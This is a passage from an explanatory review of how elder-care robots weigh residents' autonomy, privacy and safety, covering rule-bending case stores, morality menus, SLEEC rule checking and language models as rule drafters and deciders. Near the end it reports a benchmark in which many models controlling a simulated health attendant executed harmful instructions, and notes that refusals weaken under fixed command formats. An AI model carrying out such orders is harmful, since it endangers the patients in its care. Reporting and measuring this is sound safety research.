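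The medicine rule protects the resident's health, so the robot has to bend it to leave her alone, whereas in the bathroom it had to bend a rule protecting her autonomy in order to help her. Allowing both is a strength of the method, because a robot that could bend rules only to intervene would give residents less control than the rules do.

Ramanayake and Nallur took the idea of character from virtue ethics, in which people are judged by their character and learn to act well from good examples. The practitioner's cases serve as the examples. The parallel is loose, because the robot's character consists of three numbers that set thresholds and lacks a kind nurse's sense of when to stop asking.

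### Four characters and three medicines

Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots different characters. Two put a high value on autonomy, one with a very low tolerance for risk and the other with a high tolerance. The third had moderate settings throughout, and the fourth combined a high value on well-being with a high tolerance for risk. Each robot dealt with a painkiller, a blood pressure medicine and insulin, when the resident had missed either two earlier doses or none.

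*A Virtuous Care-Robot*, the slides of a talk by Ramanayake and Nallur, compares the results. In the table, "alert" means that the robot followed the rule, and "other" means that it responded differently.

| Medicine, earlier missed doses | Autonomy, very low risk | Autonomy, high risk | Moderate | Well-being, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| Painkiller, two | Other | Other | Other | Alert |
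| Blood pressure medicine, none | Other | Other | Other | Alert |
| Blood pressure medicine, two | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Insulin, none | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Insulin, two | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |

In half of the situations, the settings made no difference. All four robots immediately reported missed insulin, and reported missed blood pressure medicine after two earlier missed doses. The robot that favoured well-being reported everything except a first missed painkiller. This pattern is reasonable, but even the robots that strongly favoured autonomy would report a resident who had a good reason to skip her insulin, such as not having eaten and fearing that her blood sugar would fall too low.

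The ten "other" results include six different responses. The characters of the two robots that favoured autonomy differed only in their tolerance for risk, yet the robots responded differently from each other in all three situations where they departed from the rule. A manager who set autonomy high without thinking much about risk could therefore get a robot that behaved quite differently from what they intended.

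Moderate settings did not produce distinct behaviour either. When the resident missed a first painkiller, the moderate robot did the same as the autonomy robot with a high tolerance for risk. In the other two situations, it did the same as the cautious one. This is because a small change in a setting has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, when the robot switches to a different action. A manager can't tell from the numbers alone how the robot will behave, so they would need to see what it does in typical situations before choosing its settings.

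### What two ethicists thought

Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). They took into account each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. Most of their ratings were 3 or higher, but some characters received low ratings more often than others.

One ethicist found it unacceptable for a robot to ask the resident repeatedly to take her medicine. The rising penalty for intruding on her autonomy was supposed to limit these requests, so either the penalty rises too slowly or the thresholds are too lenient.

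The other fault is in the design itself. When the resident had missed two earlier doses of the blood pressure medicine, the second ethicist gave both autonomy robots only a neutral rating for alerting a care worker. The ethicist expected robots with this character to favour the resident's autonomy more strongly, even against the practitioner's opinion. Ramanayake and Nallur's design makes that impossible because the character settings count only when the practitioner disagrees with the rule. When both call for an alert, the robot sends one however highly it values autonomy.

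The benefit of this limit is that nobody can turn up a setting and get a robot that keeps quiet about missed insulin. Ramanayake and Nallur observe that extreme characters do not behave in extreme ways. But the limit also gives the practitioner more power than is apparent from the settings. A care home can choose a robot that "values autonomy" and still find that it overrules residents whenever the practitioner would have.

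The ethicists took each robot's character into account, so a high rating for a cautious robot may mean that it behaved as a cautious robot should, without meaning that a cautious robot is right for the resident. There were also only two ethicists, so one unusual view has a large influence on the result. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test had five ethicists, who disagreed most about refused treatment.

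### Who chooses the character

The design's main advantage, as with the Andersons' principles, is that people can trace a decision. Here, they can trace it to a rule, the practitioner's most similar cases and the settings. Staff can then correct the robot by adding a case or changing a setting.

The explanation covers the scores less completely. The designers decided that alerting a care worker reduces a resident's autonomy as much as disobeying an order does. A resident who would be glad of a nurse's visit doesn't lose autonomy in this way, but no character setting lets the robot take this into account. The settings change how high a score must be, but not the score itself. In the bathroom simulation, the designers' choice of +1, −0.7 and +0.7 as scores was enough to keep a robot outside the door for two hours.

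The care workers in the Dori survey favoured monitoring more than the medical staff did, so a case store from a care worker might produce a more intrusive robot than one from a nurse, even with identical character settings. With more money and time, Ramanayake and Nallur could collect judgements from several practitioners instead of relying on one, and mark the cases where the practitioners disagree. The robot could then follow the resident's wishes in those cases, because professional opinion doesn't clearly favour either side.

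The design did not involve residents. The resident in the 2024 simulation was a piece of software, and the person or organisation authorised to set up the 2023 robot chooses its character. A care home that fears lawsuits has a reason to set well-being high for everyone. Nothing in the software prevents each resident from choosing her own settings, although "risk propensity: 7" would mean little to most people without examples.

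In later work, Ramanayake and Nallur did involve older adults, along with care workers. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act on its own. On average, trust rose significantly more for the rule-bending robots. Participants were highly satisfied with the explanations, but these had less effect on their trust. The slides give no sample sizes. Greater trust is also only welcome if the robot deserves it. A resident might trust a robot after seeing it bend a rule when she would have wanted it to, but change her mind if it walks in on her in the bathroom.

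Ramanayake and Nallur have also tested how well the case store works for situations it does not contain. It worked better as they added cases, provided that the cases were varied and described in enough detail. But its ability to apply cases from one kind of dilemma to another was limited. The original argument for rule bending was that designers can't foresee every exception. If judgements about bathrooms don't help the robot with medicines, someone still has to foresee each kind of dilemma, though not every variation of it, and collect cases for it.

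## Menus and decisions made during care

Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, proposes settings that describe the robot's behaviour, such as whether it turns away while a resident undresses, rather than numbers such as "risk propensity: 7". The resident chooses the settings with sliders on a screen, so no software has to infer her values from scenarios. Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister, of Charles Sturt University in Australia, propose instead that designers settle some trade-offs in advance and the robot settle the rest during care, according to what the patient cares about.

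### From a chatbot to a care robot

Bendel calls the screen a morality menu. Robophilosophy's *The Birth of the Morality Menu* dates the idea to 2018, when Bendel designed menus for a telephone voice assistant and for a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. Three students then built one for a chatbot called MOBO. Its users could switch nine rules on or off, including rules about giving compliments and threatening the person it was talking to. *The morality menu project* (Bendel, 2020) concluded that a menu could be a valuable addition to certain moral machines.

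*The CARE-MOMO Project* (Bendel and Heimann, 2022) concedes that a chatbot was an unsatisfactory use for the menu and moves it to a care robot, whose users often have little say in how others treat them. Marc Heimann developed this version for Lio, which F&P Robotics makes near Zurich and which consists of a robot arm on a mobile platform. Lio delivers objects, reminds residents of appointments and patrols at night. Nurses can steer it remotely and look through its camera. Care homes in Switzerland and Germany have tried it since 2017.

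The first draft of the menu had 25 options. The university team and the company both rated them, and an algorithm combined the ratings. After the selection, 13 options remained, including three wild cards that the team had added back, partly to strengthen the moral side of the menu. Residents took no part in the selection.

| Group | Slider | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Social competence | Lio simulates some social skill through its questions and activities |
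| Social | Discretion | Lio turns away when the user changes clothes, for example |
| Social | Personality | Lio keeps to one character, such as cheeky, serious or cheerful |
| Social | Touch | Lio may touch the user outside care tasks, for instance to shake hands |
| Transparency | Remote control | Lio announces when staff are controlling it |
| Transparency | Camera | Lio announces when its camera is on |
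| Transparency | Robot reminder | Lio mentions from time to time that it is only a robot |
| Function | Danger alert | Lio alerts a carer when its sensors detect danger |
| Function | Repetition | Lio repeats an instruction to a person with dementia until she follows it or Lio has alerted staff |
| Function | Language | Lio speaks a Swiss dialect or High German |
| Function | Entertainment | Lio may offer puzzles, games and other activities |
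| Function | Waiting times | Lio fills waits with jokes or conversation |
| Function | Speed | Lio acts faster or more slowly |

Most of these items are matters of taste. The discretion slider involves a real conflict, because Lio's camera points away from the user when Lio turns round. The danger alert is the most surprising item, because a robot with the alert turned off could detect danger and tell nobody. Draper and Sorell's groups mostly wanted Louis to be able to delay an alert but not switch it off.

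Each user also fills in a profile and can add a photo, so that Lio recognises her and applies her settings. This suits a care home, where one robot serves many residents, but it also gives the robot more personal data. According to Robophilosophy's *Talk on Care Robots at Innocare 2023*, Bendel thinks service robots can support personal autonomy but weaken informational autonomy, meaning control over one's own data.

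Every page of the menu includes a note that the user can complete it with a caregiver. This lets more people use the menu, but the caregiver has an interest in some of the answers. For example, the camera slider determines whether a resident finds out that a nurse is looking in on her.

Heimann built a prototype of the menu as a working web page that stores the slider positions for a robot's software to use later. Bendel and Heimann let the company decide which options to adopt. They described trials with Lio in care homes as the next step, so the project produced no evidence about how residents would use the menu.

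### One slider and one scenario

The discretion slider sets whether Lio is discreet when the user is in an intimate situation. A scenario about the same preference might read: "You are undressing beside your bed, where you have slipped twice this month. Lio can watch you, turn away and listen, or wait outside."

The slider takes a few seconds, while the scenario takes longer to read and would need several versions, because a resident who has slipped twice may answer differently from one who has never slipped.

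Whether a menu or a scenario is easier to understand depends on the setting being chosen. Residents don't need a scenario to choose between dialect and High German. But "an intimate situation" could mean undressing to one resident and crying on the phone to another, and Lio will turn away only in the situations its programmers anticipated. The help button beside the slider gives changing clothes as an example, which leaves it unclear whether the phone call counts. The scenario gives the resident an ordinary evening to picture, though someone with a poor memory may lose track of its three options. No published study appears to have compared the two formats with older people.

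Neither format shows all the consequences of a choice. The slider carries no warning that Lio may miss a fall while its camera points at the wall. A scenario can include this warning, but it doesn't show how the software will use the answer. A resident who tells Lio to turn away may not realise that the software now gives privacy more weight when deciding whether to send her blood pressure readings to the clinic. The slider doesn't have this problem because it affects only the behaviour it names.

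A slider also stays where she left it when her circumstances change. Suppose she gives privacy a weight of 0.5 and health a weight of 0.3. Being watched scores −1 on privacy, and prompt help after a fall scores +50 on health. The total score for watching her is then 0.3 × 50 × (her risk of falling) − 0.5, which is positive when the risk exceeds one in thirty. If her usual risk is one in a hundred, the total is −0.35 and Lio should turn away. If a new sleeping pill raises the risk to one in fifteen, the total is +0.5, so by her own weights Lio should watch.

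A robot that relied on a value profile would start watching her without further instruction, breaking what she will have understood as a promise. A robot with a slider would keep turning away, following a choice she made under different conditions. Neither seems right, and it would be better to tell her about the pill and ask again.

### Deciding at the bedroom door

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, start from the idea in care ethics that carers work out what good care is while giving it. They object to van Wynsberghe's care-centred method because it has designers make the trade-offs before the robot encounters the patient.

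Their alternative, the attentive framework, divides values into two kinds. Intrinsic values are the goals of a care task, such as hygiene and safety during bathing. Designers build these into the robot. Extrinsic values, such as quietness or independence, concern how the patient wants the robot to treat her during the task. The robot ranks these separately for each patient while it is operating.

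The speed of a robot's arm is an example of a fixed trade-off. A faster arm might please a patient in a hurry but could injure her, so the designers set the speed and the robot never changes it.

In the main example of a run-time trade-off, a robot arrives outside a patient's bedroom to see that she takes her medicine. She has woken up late and is getting out of bed partly dressed. The robot assumes she is awake but doesn't know that she is partly dressed. If she values privacy most, it knocks. If she values independence most, it knocks and doesn't call a human carer. If she values social connectedness most and ranks privacy and dignity near the bottom, it lets itself in.

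The robot keeps a list for each patient that sorts values into five levels, from most to least valued. It updates the list by asking the patient or her guardian, listening to what they tell it, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. Poulsen and Burmeister think this requires "computational consciousness", and they point to LIDA, a software model based on a theory of human consciousness. In the bedroom example, though, the robot only has to look up a list and recognise that it is outside someone's bedroom. Recognising which values are at stake in less obvious situations is harder, and describing the software as conscious doesn't explain how the robot would do it.

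The framework works best when several actions lead to the same end. For example, the patient gets her reminder whether the robot knocks or walks in. In the armchair case, people may disagree about the end itself. If safety is fixed, the robot has to check on Karl, and he can choose only whether it speaks to him or comes over to look. Like any ranking, the framework also does not specify how often the robot should check.

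Whether a value is intrinsic or adjustable also depends on the task. Privacy is intrinsic in Poulsen and Burmeister's bathing example but adjustable at the bedroom door. Designers will usually have to decide which it is for each task, so they keep more power over the trade-offs than the framework suggests.

### Four experts and an online survey

In 2017, Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea by describing an imaginary medicine robot to a nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four thought it would provide good care suited to the individual. The computer scientist warned that a robot which constantly checked its understanding of a patient's values could become "insufferable". The experts also objected to the robot's attempts to persuade patients to take their medicine, which included bringing it to the patient's mouth, so Poulsen and Burmeister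 removed direct persuasion before the next stage.

That stage was an online survey with 102 respondents, 50 of whom completed it. Respondents imagined being the older person in two scenarios, and the survey changed that person's most important value twice in each. The first three rows of the table come from one scenario and the last three from the scene at the bedroom door.

| Value placed first | Robot treated them as they wished (of 50) | It did not | Would trust its decision |
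|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 45 | 2 | 40 |
| Respect | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Dignity | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Privacy | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Independence | 41 | 3 | 39 |
| Social connectedness | 38 | 10 | 37 |

Poulsen and Burmeister emphasise the average, which is 38 out of 50 in both the second and the last columns. The average obscures the result for dignity, where half the respondents felt the robot had not treated them as they wished. This may be because people understand dignity in different ways, as Poulsen and Burmeister note elsewhere in the article. But respondents did not choose the values themselves, so someone who answered "no" may have thought the robot misunderstood dignity, or may just not have wanted dignity to come first. Letting respondents rank the values before they read about the robot's decision would have separated these explanations.

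In the same survey, 82% wanted to be able to change how the robot makes decisions. Only 20% would trust it inherently, while 66% would first need to understand how it decides. The framework may not satisfy them, since Poulsen and Burmeister write that patients probably couldn't examine or change how the robot makes ethical decisions, because it is conscious. A list that patients could read and reorder would give them more of what they asked for, whether or not the robot is conscious.

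Only 12 of the 50 respondents were aged 50 to 79. Ten said they were likely or very likely to use the robot, and four would trust it inherently, a higher proportion than among younger respondents. Poulsen and Burmeister worry that some older people may be desperate enough for care to accept a technology they have never seen. Twelve people are too few to show whether that is true, and some of them may have been decades away from needing care.

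### Whether people should set the values directly

Direct control makes a robot's behaviour easier to explain. If Lio turns away while a resident undresses, her daughter can find the reason on one page of the menu, but an inferred profile has no such page. Direct control also makes consent clearer, because a resident who switches on "touch" has agreed to something specific, whereas a profile may lead the robot to do things that nobody mentioned to her.

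Settings are also easy to revise. When Ruth moves a slider, the robot doesn't have to infer what she means, as it would if she overrode the kind of profile Misselhorn proposes.

The main objection is that people may not know what a setting means until a conflict occurs. A woman who loves company might rank social connectedness first and realize what that involves only when the robot walks in while she is half dressed. In the survey, ten of the 50 respondents felt that they did not want to be treated this way, even though the scenario had told them that they welcomed unexpected visits. A resident and a programmer can also understand a word such as "dignity" differently, just as the engineers and caregivers Landuyt interviewed had different understandings of care values.

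CARE-MOMO mostly replaces values with concrete behaviours, which weakens this objection. But each slider covers only one kind of situation, so a menu that covered every situation would be too long to use. Bendel and Heimann's "social competence" slider is the quickest way to cover more situations, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Settings can also affect one another. A resident who turns on both discretion and the danger alert may believe that the alert fully protects her while she dresses, but the discretion setting means that Lio has to rely on its other sensors during that time.

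Asking the person during care avoids some of this, because she knows what is at stake. But she can't answer if she is unconscious, and if she is cold and embarrassed, she may agree to anything to get the robot to leave.

### A combined design

A combined design could use each method where it works best. The designers would fix the arm speed and require the robot to call for help when someone has fallen and doesn't respond. Vera would get a short menu of concrete behaviours. Dialect and jokes would need only a slider. When she moved a slider that involves a conflict, the screen would show her a scenario and its consequence: "You fall while dressing. Lio is facing the wall and doesn't see you. After ten minutes it asks whether you are all right." She could keep the setting, cancel it or shorten the ten minutes.

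Her answers would also give the robot a rough profile of her values. The robot would use this profile only in situations the menu doesn't cover, and only to choose between waiting and asking her.

During care, the robot would bring up a setting again when the facts behind it changed, as with the sleeping pill. If she sent it away three afternoons in a row, it could ask her at a quiet moment whether she wanted it to wait longer in future. The setting would change only if she agreed. This would keep the questions rare enough to be bearable, and the robot would no longer have to guess what her corrections meant.

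Nobody appears to have tested such a design. Bendel and Heimann built a menu without connecting it to a robot, and Poulsen and Burmeister surveyed people about a robot that did not exist. Researchers could run a first test without a robot by asking older people to set the sliders, showing them the scenario behind each one, and counting how many sliders they moved back.

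## Rules with exceptions, and the use of language models

When a resident tells Lio to turn away while she undresses, her instruction has no exceptions, so Lio keeps facing the wall even if she falls. Designers can instead write such instructions as rules with exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for this called SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind the rules. Other researchers have built software that checks the rules, and some now use language models to help repair them. Researchers have also used language models to write scenarios and make choices in a robot's place.

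### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot, still under development, that would help people get dressed at home. It has cameras, understands speech, and can open and close the curtains. The method has five stages, which ideally involve users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

1. The group lists the principles that matter for the task, drawing on Ross's duties, the law, professional codes and cultural customs. For dressing, these include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. The group doesn't rank them.
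2. For each principle, the group finds a proxy, something concrete that can stand in for it, and links the proxy to something the robot can do. One proxy for autonomy is following the user's instructions, which requires speech recognition. This gives a simple rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. The group asks when following this rule would go wrong. If the user is undressed, people outside might see her.
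4. Autonomy and privacy now conflict, so the group decides which matters more in this situation. It chooses privacy and adds an "unless" clause.
5. The group checks the longer rule for new problems. A user who can't get her curtains opened may become very upset, so the group goes back to the third stage and adds another clause.

The final rule reads, in slightly shortened form:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
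- unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Each clause overrides the ones before it. Townsend and colleagues also record which values each clause helps and harms.

| Part of the rule | Helps | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Unless she is undressed | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
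| Unless she is highly distressed | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

The group stops when further discussion no longer seems to improve the rule. Townsend and colleagues don't expect anyone to find every exception, and they present the method as a proof of concept.

The example also shows that a careful group can still produce a questionable rule. The privacy being protected belongs to the woman giving the order, and she may not mind being seen, or her window may face an empty field. The robot still refuses until she is highly distressed, which gives her a reason to shout. If it asked, "You're not dressed. Shall I still open the curtains?", it would protect her from a mistake without overruling her.

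### Checking a set of rules

A robot needs many such rules, and people with different backgrounds write them, so some will clash. The group writes the rules in a simple notation so that software can find the clashes. Each rule specifies an event, a response, and any time limit or exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to turn such rules into logical formulas that standard reasoning software can process.

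Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a program that looks for five kinds of fault. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the robot must break some rule | "When a dose is due, remind her within five minutes" and "When a dose is due, don't remind her for ten minutes" |
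| Situational conflict | The rules clash only in certain circumstances | A fire starts just after someone has fallen and refused help |
| Redundancy | The other rules already require the same thing | "Remind her within ten minutes" alongside "Remind her within five minutes" |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | No rule stops it filming in the bathroom |
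| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent the robot from doing its job | It can never call help for an unconscious person |

The program translates the whole set into logic and searches for a sequence of events that would expose a fault. To find the last two kinds, it also needs a list of things the robot must never do and things the robot must be able to do. If nobody thinks to list filming in the bathroom as unacceptable, the program won't report that the rules allow it.

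Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply this kind of checking to ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It uses a Tiago, like the robot in Landuyt's study. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
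- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calls to one minute, which always leaves time to report a fire.

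The fall rule has a worse fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot may not call for the very person who most needs help. The repaired rule therefore applies the ban only if the person is responsive, and the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers. The final version is:

- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes,
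- unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call for one minute.

This rule no longer contradicts the smoke rule, but it gives much weaker protection to someone like Louis, who falls often and doesn't want his family rushing over. Once the minute is up, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The change was made to handle a rare fire, but it shortens the time for which every refusal counts. Adding "unless the smoke alarm sounds" to the ban would have resolved the conflict and kept the four minutes. The software can confirm that either repair removes the contradiction, but someone has to notice that the two repairs treat the fallen person differently.

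Even when the rules are consistent, the robot may not obey them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot delays responding to a fall because it is fetching ingredients for a meal. Verification software compared a model of this design with the original fall rule and found a sequence of events in which the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four. The engineers would then have to change the design before anyone was hurt.

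### How well the checking works

Kolyakov and colleagues tried an earlier version of their program with eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers. The group wrote 233 rules for several systems, and the program helped find 40 faults, or about one for every six rules. This is good evidence that people need such a check, since these were specialists working carefully. It doesn't show how many faults the program missed.

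The participants complained that the program's reports contained too much irrelevant information. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the old report listed 15 readings, such as whether the user was responsive, while the new one listed only the three that mattered. Four practitioners then compared the versions, and each resolved faults faster with the new one. But each person used the two versions on different systems, so some of the gain may have come from easier cases. On the ALMI conflict, a doctor using the old version finished sooner than the philosopher and the software engineer using the new one.

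Rules can also guide a working robot. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. Separate software monitors the robot and corrects its behaviour when it is about to break a rule. In simulation and on a real robot, the software kept the robot within its rules with negligible delay.

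One of the nine rules applies when a patient stops exercising. The robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient has done too few repetitions, in which case it encourages the patient. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues put the clauses in this order so that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, which avoids needless interruptions. But the robot would also encourage a patient who stopped because of a sore knee before asking how they were. The researchers leave severe problems to another part of the robot's software.

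### Exceptions or weights

The group weighs the values when it writes each clause of a SLEEC rule, and the robot receives only the result. If the robot instead uses weights inferred from a person's choices, it has to weigh the values itself in every situation.

To see the difference in the curtains example, suppose a user's weights are 0.5 for privacy, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for psychological health. Opening the curtains when she asks scores +1 on autonomy, and −1 on privacy if she is undressed.

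| Situation | Total for opening | With weights | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressed, ground floor | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| Undressed and highly distressed (+2 on psychological health) | 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +0.2 | Open | Open |
| Undressed, fourth floor (privacy only −0.4) | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | Open | Keep closed |

The rule fails on the fourth floor because it has no exception for height. Townsend and colleagues included one in another rule, which has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone unless she lives on the third floor or above. On the fourth floor, the robot would therefore dress her with the curtains open, but would refuse to open them if they were already closed. With weights, a single lower score for privacy would cover both situations, though someone would still have to supply that score.

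Rules are better when a person wants to forbid something altogether. The man who wants no camera in his bathroom, whatever the risk, needs only one clause. A clause about being undressed is also easier to explain to her daughter than a total of −0.2.

Both methods depend on recognising the situation. It is unclear whether a user in a nightdress counts as "undressed", and "highly distressed" could mean tears or a raised voice. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user in a nightdress could then count as half undressed. This brings rules closer to weights, and someone has to decide how undressed a user must be for a rule to apply.

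SLEEC rules are also less personal than a value profile, because a group writes them before the robot meets its user. A clause such as "unless the user advises otherwise", which Townsend and colleagues use for choosing clothes, partly solves this. Calinescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to adapt the rules to individual users, since a change made in someone's home could invalidate the checks the software made beforehand.

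It would make sense to use rules for emergencies and absolute refusals, and a person's weights for choices among the actions the rules allow. The rules would make the robot call for help when someone has fallen and doesn't answer, while Karl's weights would determine how long it leaves him beside the radio.

### Language models as writers of scenarios

To find out which values a robot might affect, researchers need plausible situations for people to react to. Abbo and colleagues used ChatGPT to write such situations while developing the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that helps researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) identify these values for a planned robot. They also checked a list of values in focus groups with ethics experts.

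They began with a review of research published from 2006 to 2023. Of 734 distinct records that matched their search, they kept 43 publications, 24 of them about healthcare. They extracted 235 passages from these publications and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values. The publications came from researchers in North America and Western Europe, so the list may omit values that matter more elsewhere. The review also left out physical assistive technologies, so it is a better guide to companion robots than to robots that dress people.

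Abbo and colleagues then used ChatGPT to write four "value scenarios", stories meant to help people imagine the wider effects of a technology. The stories were about care for older people, autism therapy, children's learning and help at home. The researchers modelled their prompts on an earlier study that had used ChatGPT in the same way, and they published the prompts with the scenarios. They removed anything in the stories that hinted at moral values, so that the experts would have to find the values themselves.

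Six of the fourteen invited experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology agreed to take part. They wrote down the values they saw in each story, then reviewed the list from the literature and discussed how values depend on context, such as who uses the robot, where and for how long. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

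In the revised list, independence from other people's physical help counts as agency rather than autonomy, which now covers emotional dependence on the robot and manipulation by it. A robot that blocks Marie's way to her chair therefore threatens her agency, and one that wears her down with arguments threatens her autonomy. Draper and Sorell would call both a matter of autonomy. A designer who takes values from one list and weights from another could easily confuse autonomy with agency.

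Abbo and colleagues evaluated the finished tool in a pilot user study, which tested whether the compass helps researchers, not whether ChatGPT writes good scenarios. No published study appears to compare care scenarios from a language model with ones from carers or older people.

The stories also differ from the scenarios a robot needs to learn weights, which offer fixed options and state the risks. A language model could help write these scenarios, because it can quickly produce twenty versions of Louis's fall meant to differ only in how long he lies on the floor. Someone would have to read them all, since a stray detail, such as a worried neighbour, could also change people's answers.

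### Language models as drafters of rules

Checking software treats the names of events as unrelated labels. It detects the conflict between "call" and "do not call", but not the one between muting a robot's notifications and sending the user a warning at the same moment. People who write rules take such conflicts for granted and rarely state them.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, fill this gap by using a language model to suggest how the robot's capabilities are related, for instance that two can't happen together or that one always comes before another. GPT-4 correctly identified the clash between muting and warning. Because language models make mistakes, a separate program removes suggestions that contradict one another, and the people writing the rules review the rest.

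A language model can also help repair the rules. When the checking software finds a conflict, it reports a string of event names and clock ticks that few lawyers or ethicists can interpret. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) give this output to a language model, along with the rules and a description of the robot. The model explains the problem in plain language and suggests two repairs.

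Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faults in the rules for ALMI and another 25 to do the same for a forest-monitoring drone, using the language model for only one of the two tasks.

| Rules | Help | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| ALMI care robot | Language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
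| Forest drone | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| Forest drone | Language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

Both groups did better with the language model, even though they used it first and had more practice by the time they worked without it. But with only two groups, one quick participant could have made much of the difference. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with the syntax of the rules.

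A fault counted as repaired when the software no longer detected it, whether or not the new rule was a good one. Kleijwegt and colleagues give an example in which one rule tells the robot to call emergency support after any fall, and another forbids a call after a minor fall. Deleting the second rule removes the conflict, but Louis then gets an ambulance about once a week. Limiting the first rule to serious falls also removes it, but a fall that only looks minor may go unreported. People under time pressure may accept whichever repair the language model lists first, so the tool should also describe who would be better or worse off under each.

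Both studies used a language model to help check or repair existing rules. Neither tested whether a model could draft a care robot's rules from scratch.

### Language models as deciders

Instead of using the rules and the profile, a robot could ask a language model what to do. One advantage is that a language model can respond to situations nobody foresaw, such as the Sabbath or an anniversary. To judge whether it would respond well, researchers could give it cases like the armchair one and compare its choices with those of older people. Tests of this kind are hard to find, and most related ones measure somewhat different things.

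In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) had language models decide whom a robot should help first. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scenarios in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. A third of the 57,600 choices were about care. In these, the models chose between three residents and one for dementia therapy, between a distressed child and a distressed grandparent for comfort, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient for a rehabilitation session.

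Ng and Kasneci compared the models with people using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They checked whether the models favoured the young, for example, more strongly in the languages of countries where people also favour them more strongly. Their measure is 1 if the models and people rank the countries in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Over all the scenarios it was 0.09, which is close to no relationship. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.32.

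This is weak evidence about care, because someone who would spare a child in a crash might still comfort the grandparent first. Ng and Kasneci don't treat the two decisions as morally equivalent. The models' inconsistency is more worrying. GPT-4o mostly put the lower-status person first in care but the higher-status person first in public services such as ticket rebooking. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 care conditions but leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 service conditions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

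The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that in medical decisions, the values language models favoured depended more on who would make the final decision than on any other contextual factor. When a medical team or an individual would decide instead of a committee, the models favoured justice less, and autonomy and doing good more. A designer who writes "you are a nurse's assistant" at the top of a prompt may therefore be setting the robot's values without meaning to.

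How the user is described may also matter. *Encoding Inequity* (2025) examined how language models describe a robot's caregiving for different people, and found that the descriptions were simplified when the prompt mentioned age or disability. A robot that uses such a model to plan care might offer an older woman less than she can manage and enjoy.

Some tests use orders that a robot should simply refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 language models controlling a simulated health attendant. Seventeen of the models had violation rates above 80%. One possible reason is that robots need commands in a fixed format, and earlier research found that models refuse less reliably when they must answer in one, so a model that declines a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out when controlling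 a robot.

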